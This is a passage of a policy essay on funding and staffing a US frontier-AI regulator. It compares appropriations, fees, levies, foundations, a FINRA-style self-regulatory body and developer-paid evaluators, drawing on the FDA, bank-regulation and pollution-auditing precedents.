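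The administration can also move some money without Congress. IFP points to NIST's main research account, about 70% of which is flexible, and to a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could pay CAISI to test models they want to use. These sources would help buy equipment or deal with an emergency, but they are a poor basis for permanent staff because the commerce secretary could stop the transfers at any time.

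### Charging the developers

Many regulators charge the companies they oversee. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies, which now supply roughly 30% of its budget. A company pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. The money paid for more reviewers, and decisions became much faster.

In return, the industry gained a say in how the FDA works. Every five years officials negotiate with drug companies over target times for decisions, and Congress then renews the fees. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though the FDA disputed the finding. Congress kept some control, since the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount.

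The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the nuclear industry, partly by billing companies for staff time at over $300 an hour. Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money without making the agency financially independent. Even with this funding, its ordinary staff have the same salary ceiling as employees on the General Schedule. An AI regulator would need special authority to pay more, however it was funded.

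A regulator would have to charge about $3.2 million a model to raise $84 million a year from 26 models. If developers released only 16, its income would fall to $52 million, but its staff costs would stay the same. A fee per model would also encourage developers to combine several changes into one release and give officials a financial reason to welcome submissions.

A levy avoids these problems because each developer pays a yearly amount set by a fixed formula, whether or not it releases anything. If the covered developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. Under the Supreme Court's decision on the telephone subsidy fund, Congress could probably let the regulator set the rate within a clear statutory standard.

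The small number of developers is a bigger difficulty. If five shared the cost equally, each would supply a fifth of the regulator's income. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks until Congress abolished it in 2010, received about an eighth of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual. A Senate inquiry later found that examiners had recorded hundreds of serious problems at the bank, but that the agency had done little to force it to fix them before it failed in 2008. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their legal form, which gave the agency another reason to keep them happy.

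A single AI regulator would be safer in one respect, because a developer could not take its payments to a competing agency. Congress could further weaken the link between those payments and the regulator's budget by sending the levy to the Treasury and setting the budget separately. The regulator would then lose no money when a developer's revenue fell. This is close to the normal rule, under which agencies must generally hand over what they collect unless a statute lets them keep it. The Senate draft would let the trade agency keep $12 million of its fees.

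New York put its RAISE Act office in the Department of Financial Services, which already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. The amended act appears to charge large frontier developers in the same way. It is too early to tell whether this funding affects the office's decisions.

### Taking money from a foundation

Congress could also let donors contribute money. The EPIC Act would create a non-profit foundation to support NIST, through which companies and charities could pay for research partnerships and fellowships. Congress created a similar foundation for the FDA, the Reagan-Udall Foundation, in 2007.

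A foundation can pay fellows more than the General Schedule allows if they are not federal employees. It generally can't top up an official's salary, because a criminal law forbids outsiders from paying federal employees for their government work. Donors can also stop giving, and the most obvious donors are AI companies and people who hold their shares. IFP sees the foundation as a supplement to appropriations. Foundation money would be much better suited to a training programme or an open research prize than to evaluating a donor's model.

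### How FINRA works

Each of these arrangements keeps the staff in government, where federal pay rules apply. A self-regulatory organization would employ them outside government. Most AI proposals cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers, as the model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by members' fees and operating under the SEC. It writes and enforces rules, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider trading, licenses brokers and resolves disputes.

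Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA. Its staff inspect them, investigate complaints, and can fine or expel a member. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself. FINRA sets its own pay, and its chief executive has earned more than $2 million a year. Congress can't cut FINRA's budget in an appropriations bill.

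But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few could hurt it much by objecting to their fees. A frontier AI equivalent would have about five important members, and each would know how much the regulator depended on its fees.

### The Hassabis plan and the Treasury proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, to be overseen by the federal government. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain is probably only a few years away. The AI industry would pay for the body's staff and computing. Independent technical experts would review frontier models, using tests the body would develop with government agencies and the national laboratories.

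Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States. If the tests revealed major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so a coordinated slowdown would probably need explicit permission from Congress.

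Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis had spent months discussing the idea with the administration, other developers and European officials, and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it. A week later, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described growing support. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Amodei all run companies that the body would oversee, so their support for either design is weak evidence that it would serve the public.

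The related Treasury proposal became public three days after Hassabis's essay. Claims Journal reported that Scott Bessent's plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set safety standards, since banks feared cyberattacks and developers disliked the administration's improvised controls. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. Nobody had said which tests the new body would require, who would pay for it or how the SEC would supervise it.

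Since then, the administration has announced a voluntary framework, a presidential task force and a deadline for developers to hire outside auditors. None of these amounts to the regulator Bessent proposed. A presidential order could start a voluntary body, but making membership compulsory would take an act of Congress.

The plan solves the pay problem for the people who run the tests, but the supervising agency still needs experts who can judge the quality of the tests it approves. The SEC has experience supervising brokers but no comparable experience with frontier models. One federal team of four could in principle re-run half of the 26 yearly evaluations for roughly $2 million.

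In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI adviser) and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body reasonable but want restrictions on its funding. They compare developers that pay their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings, an arrangement that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board. The three warn that public members can also acquire conflicts of interest, so the majority may offer less protection over time.

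Under one proposal, only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for testing software that all evaluators share, while research organisations and non-profits carried out the evaluations. Each company would commit to several years of both funding and model access, including access to unreleased models, in a single agreement so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This is a good safeguard for a voluntary body, though a statute requiring both would be stronger.

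Secrecy is another difference from finance. Evaluators of a frontier model might discover national security secrets, which FINRA's inspectors don't. A private body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for foreign spies. It would need cleared staff, secure buildings and rules on what it could publish. These would make it slower and more like a government agency.

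### What happened to self-regulation in finance

*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how securities regulation began with much less government supervision than it has now. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and a later law extended this approach to brokers outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

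The exchanges were not policing themselves well enough. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules, reconsider their penalties and enforce the law directly. Private bodies still did much of the daily work, but federal officials increasingly decided how they did it.

The Constitution also limits self-regulation. Congress generally can't give a private organisation power over unwilling companies unless public officials keep the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. If a private AI body could keep a developer's main product off the market, its decisions would face the same objection. Federal approval and appeals would answer that objection but remove much of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

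Frazier would therefore have several private bodies each test for one danger, overseen by an agency that knows the subject. The cybersecurity agency would oversee cyber tests, and the health department would oversee biological ones. CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set minimum standards. Private experts could write tests and carry out audits, but only a public agency could impose penalties or stop a release.

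The division between testing and coercion is sound, and it fits what the Supreme Court said about the company that helps run the telephone subsidy fund. Competition between evaluators is riskier. Frazier admits that developers might look for the most lenient one, and the credit-rating industry gives some evidence that they would. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third large agency, Fitch. As Fitch's market share rose, its two established rivals' ratings rose too and predicted defaults less well.

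Several specialised bodies would also compete for the same few hundred evaluators. A field this small can probably support only one good team for each danger, which leaves little room for teams to compete on the same one.

### Evaluators whom developers pay

The July FRONTIER Act would use licensed private evaluators instead of one industry body. Like a self-regulatory organization, these firms could set their own salaries. The government would not have to pay for the tests, but it would still have to license the firms and check their work. The administration's order to hire auditors by 31 December creates a rougher version of this system, in which developers pay for their own auditors and nobody has published a common standard for the auditors to apply.

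An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses and pays the inspector matters a great deal. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), describes a trial run with the regulator in 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In that group, false reports that a factory met the legal limit fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution.

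The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing a frontier model. But the lesson applies directly to the FRONTIER Act. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could choose the evaluator and re-run a sample of the tests. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest.

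There are only about five frontier developers, so the government could also do the testing itself, as Khan suggests. Few private firms are qualified to audit these developers, so Congress would have to build a new auditing industry before it could rely on private audits.

IFP's figures support the case for direct testing. Keeping the number of untested models below one a year would take 20 evaluators. They would cost about $9 million a year including overheads, contracts and computing, or $350,000 for each of 26 models. Raising each evaluator's salary to $350,000 would bring the cost per model to about $500,000. Developing the tests would cost more than running them, but the government would have to do much of the development anyway to supervise private evaluators.

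Demand for testing could exceed a government team's capacity. Developers may release more versions, and a law that covered models inside the laboratories would add many more tests. Khan accepts that a mix of public and private evaluators could then make sense. The regulator could do the main tests itself and send the overflow to firms it selects and pays.

### Comparing the sources of money

Every source of money solves one problem and moves another somewhere else.

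| Source | Who can cut it | Who gains influence | Frees pay from federal limits? | Problem it solves | Problem it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations | Congress | Appropriations committees | No | Dependence on developers | The regulator depends on budget politics instead. |
| Fee per model | Congress, or developers that release less | Developers, when they negotiate deadlines | No | Cost to taxpayers | Income varies with releases, and speed may come before care. |
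| Levy through the Treasury | Congress | Congress, and large payers to a lesser degree | No | Cost to taxpayers, and swings in income | Developers lobby Congress over the formula. |
| Foundation | Donors | Donors | For fellows only | Money for training and research | The regulator has to refuse some gifts. |
| Self-regulatory organization | Its members, unless the law fixes their fees | Large developers and the supervising agency | Yes | Pay and slow hiring | The supervising agency still needs experts. |
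| Private evaluators paid by developers | Developers, when they choose a cheaper firm | Developers | Yes | A shortage of government testers | Officials must check the firms, which want repeat business. |

If there are only a few developers to regulate, the best arrangement is probably a public regulator with two sources of money. Appropriations of about $32 million a year, on IFP's figures, would pay for the people who develop tests and standards, so that no company could buy influence over the definition of safety. A levy collected by the Treasury would pay for evaluations, inspections and enforcement. Congress should provide both amounts for three years at a time, to match the length of staff contracts.

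This would still let Congress underfund the regulator, and it would not raise salaries unless the same law included a special pay authority. If Congress refuses to include one, the case for a self-regulatory organization becomes much stronger, because a private body that can hire good evaluators may be better than a public one that can't. Even then, the statute should set the members' fees, let the government choose who tests each model, and fund at least one federal team to repeat some of the tests.
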